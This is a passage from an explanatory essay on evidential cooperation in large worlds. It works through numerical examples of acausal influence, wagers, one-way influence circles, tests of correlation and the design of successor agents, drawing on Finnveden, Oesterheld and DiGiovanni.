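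Jim wrote this in 2023 and warned that it stated his views more strongly than he held them. He later published it even though he thought DiGiovanni had made the same case better. DiGiovanni is sceptical about humans and early AI systems, and adds that his scepticism probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. In a note linking to his post, DiGiovanni writes that he thinks it "basically holds up", with some disclaimers.

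He also questions whether agents should think of themselves as algorithms, which is a common way to argue that their choices match. He says that a copy of him is not him. If Alice accepts this, she can't establish a correlation with Bob just by describing both of them as running the same procedure. She needs a reason to think that whatever produces her choice also tends to produce the matching choice in Bob.

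We can estimate the effect of Jim's claim about shared origins with a simple count. Suppose clippers and staplers are equally common, and half of the agents whose choices are correlated with Alice's are her relatives, meaning agents with her kind of origin. Suppose also that all her relatives are clippers, and that unrelated agents' choices are equally correlated with hers whatever their values. Then for every four additional agents who take part, two are her relatives, one is an unrelated clipper and one is a stapler, so her influence on staplers is on average a third of her influence on clippers. If Bob is in the same position, the combined leverage has to exceed 9, but the paperclip example has only 6. With ten equally common value systems instead of two, Alice's average influence on agents with any one of the other value systems falls to 1/11 of her influence on clippers.

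But an agent's relatives may be a tiny minority of those who share its values. In the next table, Alice has an influence of 0.5 on each of her relatives and 0.001 on everyone else. The last column gives the leverage each side needs if both are in her position.

| Share of agents with Alice's values who are her relatives | Average influence on agents with her values | Influence on other values ÷ influence on same values | Leverage each side needs |
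| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0509 | 0.02 | 51 |
| 1% | 0.0060 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.0015 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.00105 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

If Alice values something peculiar to her own species, most agents who share her values are probably related to her, and her case belongs at the top of the table or above it. If she wants less suffering, a goal that many unrelated species might have, her case could belong near the bottom. Jim would reject the two lower rows because most of the agents who match Alice in those rows are unrelated to her. So the disagreement is largely about how often unrelated agents reach the same decision for the same reasons, and nobody has direct evidence about that.

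The argument from fragility is weaker than the argument from shared origins. Jim assumes for simplicity that two agents' choices are either linked or not linked. If influence comes in degrees, moods and other accidents reduce it without removing it. Suppose two agents' reasoning always gives the same answer, but each agent has a 30% chance of being in a mood that makes her ignore the answer and pick at random. The influence between them is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Moods reduce the influence between two clippers and between a clipper and a stapler by the same factor, so they don't change the ratio.

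Exact copies are an exception, because they have the same moods at the same moments. But they also have the same values, so if accidents removed nearly all of Alice's influence on agents other than her copies, she would have nobody to trade with. Fragility therefore threatens cooperation only if it is so severe that exact copies, presumably a very small part of the population, make up a large part of an agent's total influence.

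A common reply to the sceptics is that the details of agents' situations don't matter because they all face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to promoting the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment. A clipper and a stapler could have the same reasons for making it, whatever their histories. The idea is also natural enough that many agents would think of it.

Forming an intention doesn't make one's future self carry it out. Suppose Alice resolves on Monday to help other values, and on Friday she has a chance to do so by making staples. By then she already knows what she resolved, so her choice on Friday gives her no further evidence about agents who are still considering the resolution. It is evidence about agents in roughly her Friday position, who face a particular sacrifice, and their positions differ much more than those of agents considering the resolution.

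She could try to bind herself less directly, such as by spending time with people who have different values until she starts to care about what they care about. But fewer distant agents face a choice like that. She would also risk changing her values permanently because of an argument she might later reject. The reply works better for an agent that can really bind itself, and can release itself if it finds a mistake in the argument.

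Even if Alice can answer these objections, she still has to cooperate on behalf of the right values, which Jim treats as the main obstacle. Any partners with other values may not be typical of superrational agents, because they must have come to reason like her in one of the few ways possible. Predicting their values would take very accurate simulations, which Jim expects to use more resources than any trade could return. An agent who guesses is more likely to give something away for nothing than to gain. Jim therefore recommends that people act as they would have without ECL until somebody finds a good way to predict those values.

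This may be too pessimistic about partners who closely resemble Alice. Her relatives needn't all share her values, although we assumed above that they do. Humans have much the same genes and architecture and still disagree about what matters. If near-copies of human civilisation exist elsewhere, some people there will reason like Alice but have different values, which she can learn about by talking to her neighbours. This group is much smaller than the one Oesterheld had in mind, and its members may have less to offer one another because their means are so similar.

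Alice may also lack a single exact estimate of the ratio. DiGiovanni considers the uncritical use of exact probabilities a more serious mistake than those he finds in ECL. If Alice and Bob can say only that the ratio lies between 0.2 and 0.8 on each side, the score in the paperclip example lies between 0.24 and 3.84, so they can't tell whether a deal is possible, let alone choose its terms.

### Betting that correlations reach far

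If Alice can't settle the question, she might consider the stakes. Treutlein's 2018 essay "Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality" is on CLR's list of work on ECL. A wager for strong correlations goes roughly as follows.

Suppose Alice thinks that her choice is probably linked only to those of 1,000 exact copies of her. If so, cooperating would lose her values a net 1,000 paperclips. But she gives a 5% probability to the wide view, on which her influences on the million clippers and million staplers are 0.2 and 0.1. At k = 2.5, cooperating would then gain 50,000 paperclips. Her expected gain from cooperating is 0.05 × 50,000 − 0.95 × 1,000, or about 1,550 paperclips, so she should cooperate even though she thinks the wide view is very probably wrong. The expected gain is positive as long as she gives the wide view a probability above about 2%.

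This argument leaves out a third possibility. Alice's influence might extend well beyond exact copies but not to agents with different values. If her influence is 0.2 on each clipper and zero on each stapler, her cooperating means that about 200,000 other clippers each give up a paperclip and nobody makes any in return. The stakes are then four times as high as on the wide view, and they count against cooperating.

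If Alice gives 5% to each of these two views and 90% to the narrow one, she can expect to lose about 8,400 paperclips. Ignoring the exact copies, she should accept the wager only if she considers the wide view more than four times as likely as the view on which influence stops at shared values.

If the last two views are equally likely, Alice needs k to be more than 4. If Bob has the same doubts, he needs k to be less than 1.5, so no change of terms makes the deal work for both. These limits come from putting each agent's average influence into the trade condition, so the wager adds no reason to cooperate beyond what the condition already contains. It shows that one can safely give the narrow view little weight, but it doesn't help Alice choose between the other two views, which is where Jim and DiGiovanni disagree with Oesterheld.

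### Influence that leads to harm

So far, more influence on distant agents has meant more help from them, but Alice's cooperation might also be evidence that some of them are harming her values. The simplest case would be a stapler who does the opposite of whatever she does. This is hard to believe, because similar reasoning should lead to similar choices, and the stapler would need some reason to reach the opposite conclusion.

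Third parties are a more realistic source of harm. Carol, in another distant world, wants as few paperclips as possible. If Bob becomes a cooperator, he may help Carol as well as Alice, and he would help Carol by melting paperclips.

A small increase in the risk of harm is enough to ruin a deal with narrow terms. Suppose that Alice's taking part makes each stapler 10 percentage points more likely to help her, but also 1 point more likely to do an equal amount of harm, and that the same is true for Bob. The net influence across values is then 0.09, and k must be between about 2.2 and 2.7. If the risk of harm rises by 2 points instead, Alice needs k above 2.5 and Bob needs it below 2.4, so no value of k works for both.

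Carol would keep cooperating even if Alice refused in the hope that other agents would refuse too. Alice would be refusing because cooperation is bad for her values, and Carol, for whom it is good, has no such reason. Bob would also continue if he gains from dealing with Carol. Alice would suffer the same harm from the cooperation that helps Carol, and would lose any help she might have received herself. She should therefore count only the harm that her own participation makes more likely, which may be a small part of the harm that cooperators do to her values.

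Some proponents of ECL conclude that an agent should judge whether cooperation does good overall from a standpoint that doesn't favour its own values, such as its best guess about the values of agents across the universe. It would be surprising if cooperation were bad from that standpoint, because staying out would then itself be a way of helping everyone else. This argument is convincing about whether Alice can prevent the harm by refusing, but it doesn't show that she gains by taking part. If agents like Carol are as numerous as clippers and a compromise gives both the same weight, their wishes about paperclips cancel out, and other cooperators would have no reason to make paperclips for Alice.

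There could also be agents who decide exactly as Alice does but have the opposite goals. When she makes a choice that brings her more resources, they do the same, and they use those resources against everything she values. If she thought such agents were as common as agents who share her goals, the bad news her choice gives her about the first group would cancel the good news about the second.

This possibility also weakens a wager for EDT. Someone who is unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT might choose EDT because much more is at stake if her choices are evidence about many other agents. The extra stakes disappear if half of those agents are working against her.

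There are some reasons to expect the balance to be in Alice's favour. Evolution may lead many species to prefer happiness to suffering, for instance, and few to prefer the reverse. Whatever gives an agent its way of deciding probably also influences its values, in which case agents who decide as Alice does will seldom want the opposite of what she wants. But Jim's argument relies on the same link between values and reasoning. A stronger link reduces Alice's influence on Bob as well as the risk from agents with opposite values.

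### Estimates that nothing can correct

Even very intelligent agents might not agree about all these numbers. They would presumably agree about arithmetic, because an agent who kept making false predictions about it would find out, but estimates of acausal influence don't get corrected in this way.

An influence is the difference between two conditional probabilities. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob is 90% likely to pay if she pays and 30% likely to pay if she refuses, so her influence is 0.6. If she pays and later learns what Bob did, that can test only the 90% estimate. Nothing can test the 30% estimate, because she didn't refuse. If Alice and Bob are both deterministic programs, it was mathematically impossible for her program to refuse, just as it is impossible for 91 to be prime. There may be no fact about what Bob's program would have done if hers had refused.

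Agents who think about such questions rely on rules of thumb that have worked well on questions with answers. They can test these rules on theorems or on programs they can run. Two very capable agents may therefore agree about every statement that either could check, yet use rules that give different answers about cases that never arise. Learning more mathematics won't necessarily bring those answers closer together.

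Such a disagreement can last indefinitely. Suppose Alice's rules imply that a certain commitment would put Bob off, so she doesn't make it, but Bob's rules imply that he would have welcomed it. Both are worse off, but neither makes a prediction that turns out false, so neither has a reason to change their rules.

Agents who meet repeatedly could sometimes choose at random whether to cooperate and see what the others do, although a random refusal might end an arrangement that was working. Distant agents can't learn this way because they never see one another's choices.

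Perhaps a small set of methods is best for predicting almost anything, and all very capable agents find it. Their estimates of influence would then agree closely enough for practical purposes. But if better methods keep appearing as problems get harder, and each changes some of the answers about cases that never occur, we have less reason to expect agreement.

Disagreement can rule out a deal that either agent's view would allow. In the earlier example of a million clippers and a million staplers, the influence between the groups is 0.1 in each direction. Alice thinks clippers are especially similar to one another, and Bob thinks the same about staplers.

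| Whose estimates | Clippers' influence on one another | Staplers' influence on one another | Values of k that suit both sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's | 0.30 | 0.12 | 3 to 5 |
| Bob's | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1.2 to 2 |
| The average of the two | 0.21 | 0.21 | 2.1 to 2.9 |

The clippers and staplers could make a deal if everyone shared Alice's estimates, or if everyone shared Bob's. But each side judges by its own beliefs. Alice needs k to be above 3 and Bob needs it to be below 2, so no k suits both. If each instead thought the other group was the especially similar one, any k between 1.2 and 5 would suit both.

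The last row suggests a compromise, but it works only if they actually revise their estimates. By her original estimates, Alice still expects to lose at k = 2.5, because each stapler's contribution gains her an expected 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 paperclips, while each clipper's loses her 0.30.

Agents who share the same values and can talk to each other have better options. Suppose two researchers want to advise the same group on whether to make a small sacrifice for distant paperclip maximisers, and one thinks the correlation is strong while the other thinks it is weak. They could test the methods behind their estimates on questions whose answers they can check, and give more weight to the method with the better record. If one method does better on thousands of other questions about how complicated programs behave, they have some reason to trust it on this one. Averaging the estimates would ignore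 how the researchers reached them.

A more thorough version would pool all their methods and observations from the beginning. Logical induction, a formal model of how a limited reasoner can learn about mathematics, suggests how this could work. In this model, many simple traders bet on mathematical statements, and those who predict well have more influence on the overall probabilities. The researchers could put both sets of traders into one market and let them compete on everything either researcher has observed. This would take much more computation than comparing track records, but it would also show which traders had done well only because their original competitors predicted badly.

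Both procedures assume that if a method succeeds on questions with known answers, it will also succeed on questions without them. Both also risk producing a method that has learned enough about a distant agent to predict its choice, in which case one's own choice provides no further evidence about it.

Alice and Bob can't talk, so they can't pool anything. Each could imagine the other's methods and estimate what both would conclude after a fair comparison. But each would have to use their own methods to do this, so they might disagree about the result as well.

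### When players can observe their similarity

Alice's task would be much easier if someone could measure how alike she and Bob are. Suppose that in the original dollar game, where each player can pay $1 to give the other $3, both write down a rule for choosing. A device compares the two rules and shows both players a number, which is 0 if the rules are identical and higher the more they differ. Each player must then follow their own rule.

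Suppose Alice and Bob both write "pay if the number is below 0.1, otherwise refuse". The device shows 0, both pay, and each ends up with $2. If Alice replaces her rule with "never pay", the device shows a higher number, Bob refuses, and she gets nothing. So even if she follows CDT, she has a reason to keep the cooperative rule, because changing it would cause Bob to refuse.

The device needn't be perfect. Suppose that when the rules are identical, it shows too high a number 10% of the time and both players refuse to pay, which lowers each player's average payoff to $1.80. If Alice switches to never paying, she gets $3 whenever the device fails to detect the difference between their rules, so the cooperative rule is still better for her as long as that happens less than 60% of the time.

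In ECL, the no-prediction assumption rules out such a device. Alice has to guess how similar Bob is to her, and her choice of rule doesn't affect anything he observes, so her decision depends heavily on her estimates of influence.

A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* says that learning a lot about one's partner seems good for ordinary acausal trade but bad for ECL, and suspects this is because the two cases involve learning different kinds of things. The device and Oesterheld's postal clerk fit that explanation. The device shows Alice how similar Bob's rule is to hers, which gives her a reason to cooperate. The clerk tells a player what the others will do, so her own choice no longer gives her evidence about theirs.

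A device for clippers and staplers would be harder to build. Their rules would require different actions. For example, a clipper might have to give up one paperclip and a stapler might have to make two and a half. The device's builder would therefore have to decide which pairs of rules count as similar. If the device compared only whether each side gave something up, a stapler could make a single paperclip and still be counted as a perfect match.

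## When influence is unequal, and when to gather evidence about it

In most of the examples so far, Alice and Bob had equal influence on each other. But an influence describes one agent's beliefs, so the two influences can differ without either agent making a mistake.

They can differ even if Alice and Bob agree about every probability. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that both of them pay, a 40% chance that only Bob pays, and a 10% chance that neither does. Bob is then 100% likely to pay if Alice pays and 80% likely if she refuses, so her influence on him is 0.2. Alice is about 56% likely to pay if Bob pays and certain to refuse if he refuses, so his influence on her is 0.56. In general, if P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob pay, and the two agents agree about all the probabilities,

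c_AB × P(A) × (1 − P(A)) = c_BA × P(B) × (1 − P(B)).

So the agent whose choice is easier to guess in advance has the greater influence. The equation also means that if neither choice is certain, either both influences are zero or neither is. For influence to run in only one direction, Alice and Bob must have different information or different starting beliefs.

### A circle in which influence runs one way

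Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a game in which different information has this effect. Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to one neighbour. Alice can send money only to Carol, Carol only to Bob, and Bob only to Alice. Before deciding, each learns whether that neighbour has paid. Alice, for example, learns whether Carol paid Bob.

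Suppose they all think alike but are quite unsure what the others will do. Alice has heard nothing about Bob's choice, so her own choice is substantial evidence about it. Bob has already heard what Alice did, so his choice gives him little further evidence about hers. So Alice reasonably thinks she influences Bob, while Bob reasonably thinks he has little influence on her.

The game picks a starting player at random. That player has no earlier choice to learn about, so their report is based on a coin toss. Nobody knows who the starting player is, so each of the three players has a one-in-three chance of hearing a worthless report. Bob therefore believes he still has some influence on Alice, because she might not have chosen yet when he hears a report of her choice. In a circle of 100 players, the chance of a worthless report would be only 1%.

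Alice should pay Carol even though she has little influence on Carol. Only Bob can send Alice money, so she cares only about whether her paying is evidence that Bob will pay. If her influence on him is 0.5, her expected gain from paying is 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4.

However, this game breaks the no-prediction assumption. Bob sees what Alice did, so her choice affects what he learns as well as giving her evidence about how he reasons. For example, if Alice hears that Carol paid but refuses to pay herself, Bob hears a different report than she did, which may make their choices less similar. Finnveden thinks the players will probably pay regardless of which report they hear, because the argument "if I pay, the person who can pay me probably will too" is the same in both cases.

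He doesn't think lopsided beliefs require a special set-up like this one. If an influence is just an agent's own probabilities, agents who rely on different intuitions may assign different ones, and it isn't clear why they should usually match. But he leaves open that reasonable beliefs might have to meet conditions that often make them symmetric.

### Paying the agent who can influence you

In Finnveden's next game, unlike in the circle, players can choose whom to pay. Each of the three has two buttons, one for each of the other players. Pressing a button costs $1 and sends that player $3. Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has 0.5 on Carol, and Carol has 0.5 on Alice. The influences in the other direction are zero. The no-prediction assumption holds again, and we take these beliefs as given.

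Alice has reason to pay Carol, who can influence her, because the matching choice for Bob is then to pay Alice. If Alice instead pays Bob, whom she can influence, the matching choice for Bob is to pay Carol, whom he can influence. Alice would then have spent a dollar to make it more likely that Carol gets $3.

| Whom Alice pays | What becomes 50 points more likely | Alice's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
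| Nobody | – | $0.00 |
| Carol | Bob pays Alice | 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 |
| Bob | Bob pays Carol | −$1.00 |
| Both | Bob pays both Alice and Carol | 0.5 × $3 − $2 = −$0.50 |

If Carol paid the person she could influence, she would pay Alice. But Alice can't make this more likely by paying Bob, because she has no influence on Carol.

All three can reason this way. Alice pays Carol, Carol pays Bob and Bob pays Alice, and each ends up with $2. The money moves around the circle in the opposite direction to the influence.

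Finnveden concludes that an agent should help those who think they can influence it. If an agent doesn't think it can influence Alice, she probably has no acausal reason to help it. In a phrasing he credits to Joe Carlsmith, Alice should do the dance that she wants the people she can influence to be doing. She wants Bob to help people who think they can influence him, because she is one of them, so she helps people who think they can influence her.

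He compares this with two other features of ECL. Alice should favour agents she is well placed to help, whether or not they are well placed to help her. She should also favour agents who think she is powerful, whether or not she thinks they are powerful. Existing is one way to have power, so if some distant agents think Alice is especially likely to exist, they care more about what she does, and she has more reason to help them than agents who think she probably doesn't exist.

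The three influences needn't be equal. Suppose that Carol's influence on Alice is only 0.2, while the other two are still 0.5. If everyone pays $1, Carol expects to gain 60 cents for her dollar, so she refuses. But if they can choose how much to pay, and every dollar still becomes three, a deal is possible:

| | Pays | Receives if the others take part | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | $2.00 to Carol | $4.20 from Bob | 0.5 × $4.20 − $2.00 = $0.10 |
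| Bob | $1.40 to Alice | $3.00 from Carol | 0.5 × $3.00 − $1.40 = $0.10 |
| Carol | $1.00 to Bob | $6.00 from Alice | 0.2 × $6.00 − $1.00 = $0.20 |

The product of the influences and leverages is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1.35, above the required 1. Alice now has to contribute the most, because Carol has little influence on her and so benefits from taking part only if Alice's contribution is large.

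### Circles and infinite lines

This works only if the influence eventually leads back to where it started. If Carol has no influence on anybody, she has no reason to pay Bob. Bob was going to pay Alice only because his paying was evidence that Carol would pay him, so he has no reason to pay either. Alice can work this out, so she keeps her money too. Her influence of 0.5 on Bob is no use to her if he has nobody to influence himself, because he then has no reason to pay.

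The agents can form an infinite line instead of a circle. Suppose they are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each has an influence of 0.5 on the next. Agent 7 pays agent 6, because this is evidence that agent 8 will pay agent 7. Agent 8 has the same reason to pay agent 7, and so on without end. Agent 1 gets money from agent 2 and has nobody to pay. If the line stopped at agent 100, that agent would have no reason to pay agent 99, because nobody could pay it in turn. Agent 99 would then have no reason to pay agent 98, and so on back down the line.

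Oesterheld found the same two patterns in 2017 when he asked who can benefit whom, rather than who can influence whom. In the circle with the clapping hands and the whirring antenna, each agent can help only one other agent. In the game with the buttons, any agent can help any other, but influence runs in only one direction. Finnveden summarises the result as showing that either kind of one-way relation can support cooperation if the agents form a closed circle or an infinite line.

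The circle only needs to exist in the agents' expectations, so people in a finite line could have reason to give to one another as long as they didn't know their positions.

### Whether to pay for a test

If influence matters so much, it seems an agent should try to find out how much she has. In the button game, Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, but this might be because she is unsure whether their choices are fully linked or not linked at all. Finnveden adds three tests to the game to see how much she should give up to learn about her influence.

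Each test costs 10 cents and answers one question, to which the answer is equally likely to be yes or no:

- Test a: does Alice influence Bob?
- Test b: does Bob influence Carol?
- Test c: does Carol influence Alice?

The influence is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The three answers are independent. Anyone can take any of the tests, and each player commits in advance to a policy that specifies which tests to take and whom to pay after each possible result.

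Alice could pay Carol without testing anything, which is worth 50 cents as before. But her only reason for paying Carol is her influence on Bob, so she might take test a and pay only if the answer is yes. This saves her the dollar half of the time. However, Bob's matching policy is to take test b and pay Alice only if *he* influences Carol, so even when Alice influences Bob, there is now only a 50% chance that he pays her. Her expected winnings fall from $1.50 to 0.5 × 0.5 × $3 = $0.75, and this 75-cent loss is more than the 50 cents she saves on average.

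Alice does much better by taking test c and paying Carol only if Carol influences her. She still pays only half the time. Bob's matching policy is to take test a and pay Alice only if she influences him. Whenever Alice's choice of policy influences Bob, his test comes out yes and he pays, so she loses nothing that her choice could have won.

| Alice's policy | Cost of tests | Expected payment to Carol | Expected winnings through Bob | Expected gain |
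| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay without testing | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if Alice influences Bob | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Pay only if Carol influences Alice | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.90 |
| Pay only if both are true | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.75 | $0.30 |

Test c is worth taking if it costs less than 50 cents. Test a wouldn't be worth using this way even if it were free, since the gain would then be only 25 cents.

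The group does better if all three pay without testing. Each then ends up with $2, compared with an average of 90 cents if all three follow the 90-cent policy. That policy prevents half of the payments, each of which would have turned $1 into $3. Alice still prefers the test because she counts only the money that her own choice makes more likely. If she has no influence on Bob, she gains nothing by paying Carol, because it doesn't make Bob more likely to pay her. Two players with no influence on each other refuse to pay in a prisoner's dilemma for the same reason.

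Finnveden thinks the result generalises. If several agents think they may be able to influence Alice, she should investigate the questions that determine whether they can, and favour the agents for whom the answers are positive. Even slight evidence should slightly change how readily she helps someone. But she has no reason to investigate her own influence on others, except where it bears on something else, such as who can influence her.

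He calls this conclusion "quite wild". Taken literally, it suggests that an agent should go with her first instinct about whom she can influence, use that to decide how interested she is in cooperating, and never think about the question again. He doesn't believe that is quite right, at least in spirit, but he admits it is closer to the truth than he expected and says he is still puzzled. He also thinks the conclusion depends on the no-prediction assumption. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the player probably wants to know how reliable the predictor is.

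Finnveden's analogy with a market makes the result less strange. People enter a room with various goods and trade them for a common currency, which they can borrow freely but must pay back before leaving. Everyone who buys must therefore also sell, so trade needs the same closed circles as before. What someone gets depends on how much they want other people's goods and how much others will pay for theirs. Alice's influence on Bob is like a taste for Bob's goods. The greater her influence, the more she has to gain from what Bob does, and the better Bob's bargaining position. This fits the deal in which Alice had to give the most, since Carol's weak influence on Alice was like weak demand for Alice's goods.

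Suppose the people in the room aren't sure how useful the goods are. Investigating makes the goods more likely to go to whoever has most use for them, which can benefit everyone. It also changes how much each person can get for their own goods. Some may gain and others lose from this, but there is no overall gain, and people who dislike risk would rather avoid it. They might do best to set everyone's bargaining power using their current beliefs before examining the goods. Similarly, Alice wants to know who can influence her so that she can direct her help to them. The agents who help her, rather than Alice, need to know whether she can influence them.

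### Tests that tell both sides the same thing

The distinction between influencing and being influenced disappears when one test measures both. Suppose Alice and Bob play the original game, in which each can pay $1 to send the other $3, and a test shows whether their influence on each other is 0.5 or 0.1. Paying gains 50 cents if their influence is 0.5 and loses 70 cents if it is 0.1. Let p be the probability that the test shows 0.5.

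Paying without testing is worth 0.5p − 0.7(1 − p) dollars, while testing and paying only after a good result is worth 0.5p minus the price of the test. If p is 50%, paying without testing loses 10 cents on average, but testing is worthwhile at any price below 25 cents. If p is 80%, paying without testing gains 26 cents on average, and testing first is better if the test is priced below 14 cents. So, as common sense suggests, both players will buy a sufficiently cheap test whenever its result could change whether the deal is worthwhile.

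A test can also make a deal possible between large populations. In the paperclip example, suppose staples cost $2 in Alice's world instead of $1, so her leverage is 3. With influences of 0.1 across values and 0.2 within each group, the clippers need each stapler to make more than 2 paperclips, but the staplers will make fewer than 1.5, so there is no deal. Now suppose the 0.1 is an average, and the influence across values is equally likely to be 0.18 or 0.02. If a test that takes few resources shows that it is 0.18, both sides will accept any number of paperclips per stapler between about 1.1 and 2.7. If the test shows 0.02, there is still no deal. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL with Evidence* (2023) extends the trade condition to agents who can gather evidence about how strongly they are correlated.

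Alice and Bob may disagree about what the test will show. In the original game, suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that their influence is 0.5, and he thinks there is a 50% chance. If they test and both pay only after a good result, she expects to gain 5 cents and he expects 25, before the cost of the test. So they can both accept a test that costs less than 5 cents. If it costs 10 cents, only Bob would expect to gain from testing. He shouldn't treat his testing as evidence that Alice will test, because she would expect to lose money.

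They can do better by betting on the result. Suppose Alice still pays only if the influence turns out to be 0.5, but Bob pays only if it turns out to be 0.1, and these now count as analogous policies. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it is 0.1, so she expects 0.9 × 0.1 × $3 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.17 instead of $0.05. Bob thinks the two results are equally likely, so he still expects $0.25. With slightly different numbers, both would prefer the bet.

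Finnveden doesn't think this reveals anything new about acausal influence, since people with different beliefs can bet on anything, and those with bad beliefs will lose. The bet also requires each party to know that the other disagrees and still not change their mind. Robert Aumann proved that this can't happen between ideal reasoners who started with the same beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's current beliefs.

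In the simplest case, a test of influence is a search for facts about Bob. Alice knows which kinds of algorithm her decisions correlate with but doesn't know which kind Bob uses. In a harder case, she already has all the facts she will ever get about both of them but doesn't know what probabilities those facts justify. The test is then further thought, and the result is positive if she would conclude on reflection that the correlation is strong. The same arithmetic can describe both cases, but ordinary probability theory has no good account of uncertainty about philosophical questions, so Finnveden expects strange problems in the harder case.

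### What an agent wants from its successor

So far, Alice has either made a single choice or committed to a policy. She might instead design another agent to make her decisions. This successor's correlations with distant agents might be much stronger than hers, but Finnveden argues that an evidential agent like Alice has no reason to want a successor that makes full use of them.

In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the two successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice and Bob can each choose a successor that always refuses to pay or one that follows an updateless version of EDT, which judges its options by the beliefs its designer started with, whatever it has learned since. Two updateless successors would almost certainly make the same choice. But Alice thinks her choice of successor is no evidence about which one Bob chooses, or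 about what any successor does. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob chooses the updateless one.

The updateless successor would pay. It treats its own paying as evidence that Bob's successor also pays, provided that successor is updateless too. It therefore values paying at 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and refusing at about $0. Bob's updateless successor would pay for the same reason.

But Alice is choosing which successor to deploy, not whether to pay. If she deploys the updateless successor, she can expect $4. If she deploys the one that refuses, there is still a 50% chance that Bob's successor pays, so she can expect $5, and she deploys that one. The strong correlation between the two updateless successors doesn't help her, because her choice isn't evidence about anything on Bob's side.

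Alice would decide differently if she did have influence on Bob. If deploying the updateless successor made Bob 50 percentage points more likely to deploy his, this would be worth $5 to her and cost only $1. So whether she wants a successor that pays depends on her correlations when she chooses it. It also depends on the no-prediction assumption, because if Alice and Bob could see each other's successors before the game, the updateless one would be much better than one that always refuses.

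Finnveden suspects that this is true in general. An EDT agent would want its successor to help the agents that the parent was correlated with, and to ignore any new correlations the successor has. For example, if the successor discovers that it runs almost the same code as some distant system that had no connection with Alice's choice, it shouldn't start helping that system.

The successor should keep gathering evidence about the parent's correlations, though. Suppose Alice was unsure whether Carol could influence her when she handed over to her successor. The successor should help Carol more if it later learns that she could, and stop helping her if it learns that she couldn't. This is test c again, with the successor taking it on Alice's behalf.

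Most agents can't design a successor to these specifications and just become slightly different agents who know more. On Monday, Alice wants her help to go to agents who can influence her that day, but on Friday she will want to help those who can influence her then. Suppose she could read a book on Monday that would show whether Carol can influence her. If the book is only about Carol's influence on Monday's choice, Alice won't act on it on Friday. If it is only about Friday's choice, she has no reason on Monday to want Friday's decision to reflect it. If it is about both, she has a reason to read it, because on Friday she will act on it in the way she wants on Monday. It can also be worth reading if it is about Carol's influence on Monday and another agent's influence on Friday, provided Carol and that agent share the same values.

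### Evidence that destroys influence

Some evidence would ruin these arrangements if agents used it. Suppose Alice decides whether to pay and then asks how much influence Carol has on her. If Alice has decided to pay, the probability that she pays is 100% whatever Carol does. If she has decided to refuse, it is 0% whatever Carol does. Carol's influence seems to be zero in both cases. An agent who used this evidence would always conclude that nobody can influence her, so she would never help anyone. If the others did the same, all the gains would disappear.

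The tests don't have this effect. They can raise or lower an estimate of Carol's influence, but they don't change it on average. Suppose e is some fact that Alice might learn. By Carol's original beliefs, the probability that Alice pays if Carol pays is

P(e | Carol pays) × P(Alice pays | Carol pays, e) + P(not e | Carol pays) × P(Alice pays | Carol pays, not e),

and the same expression with "refuses" in place of "pays" for Carol gives the probability that Alice pays if Carol refuses. If Carol's choice is no evidence about e, then P(e) has the same value in both expressions. Subtracting one from the other gives

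c_CA = P(e) × c_CA(given e) + P(not e) × c_CA(given not e).

For test c, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is Carol's original influence. Learning the answer moves Alice's help towards the cases where Carol's influence is real, without reducing the total.

The equation fails if e is Alice's own choice, because Carol's choice is evidence about Alice's. Carol's influence on Alice consists only of this evidential link. Finnveden guesses that, under the no-prediction assumption, Alice can safely use any information except her own choice and whatever that choice causes. Without the assumption, she has to be more careful, because a report that predicts people's choices, like the postal clerk's, can destroy influence before anyone has acted.

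Evidence can also do harm by changing an agent's bargaining position. Suppose either Alice or Bob will gain control of a large fortune, with equal probability, and the winner can give up $1 to send the loser $3. Each has an influence of 0.5 on the other. If they decide before they know who has won, an agent who chooses to pay expects to lose $1 half the time and to receive 0.5 × $3 the other half, for an average gain of 25 cents. If Alice already knows that she has won, she also knows that Bob has nothing to send her, so paying would only cost her $1.

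So if Alice can't commit, she may have reason not to find out who has won until after the money has gone. If she looks early, this is evidence that Bob would also look early, and she loses the help he would have given her if he had won. This reason applies only to information that predictably makes people withdraw from a deal. If Alice's looking wouldn't make anyone worse off, nobody has a matching reason to avoid looking, and her not looking would be no evidence that others won't look.

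If other agents can observe that people like Alice gather a certain kind of evidence, they might respond in ways that hurt her, though the no-prediction assumption excludes this. Also, if her values partly conflict with Bob's, anything that makes her later self more capable could harm him, especially if she learns how to escape a deal she had tried to commit to.

Apart from such cases, Finnveden thinks that new evidence doesn't harm an ordinary EDT agent as long as it doesn't change the agent's correlations with others or reveal too much about its bargaining position. An agent that could design its successor would want one that avoids both problems. The successor would decide whom to help based on who was correlated with its parent, and would keep to deals that its parent had reason to accept before knowing who would win. Finnveden doesn't know exactly what algorithm would do this, but he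 expects the problem about bargaining positions to be fairly easy to solve.

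## Applying the method to other civilisations and to AI systems

Unlike the clippers and staplers, a real civilisation doesn't know what distant civilisations value, what they could do for it, or how many of them reason as it does. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden avoids needing much of this information by working with averages. He considers a choice between benefiting our own values by x units and benefiting the values of a randomly chosen distant civilisation by 1 unit, and asks how large x must be before we should benefit our own.

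### Helping a random civilisation

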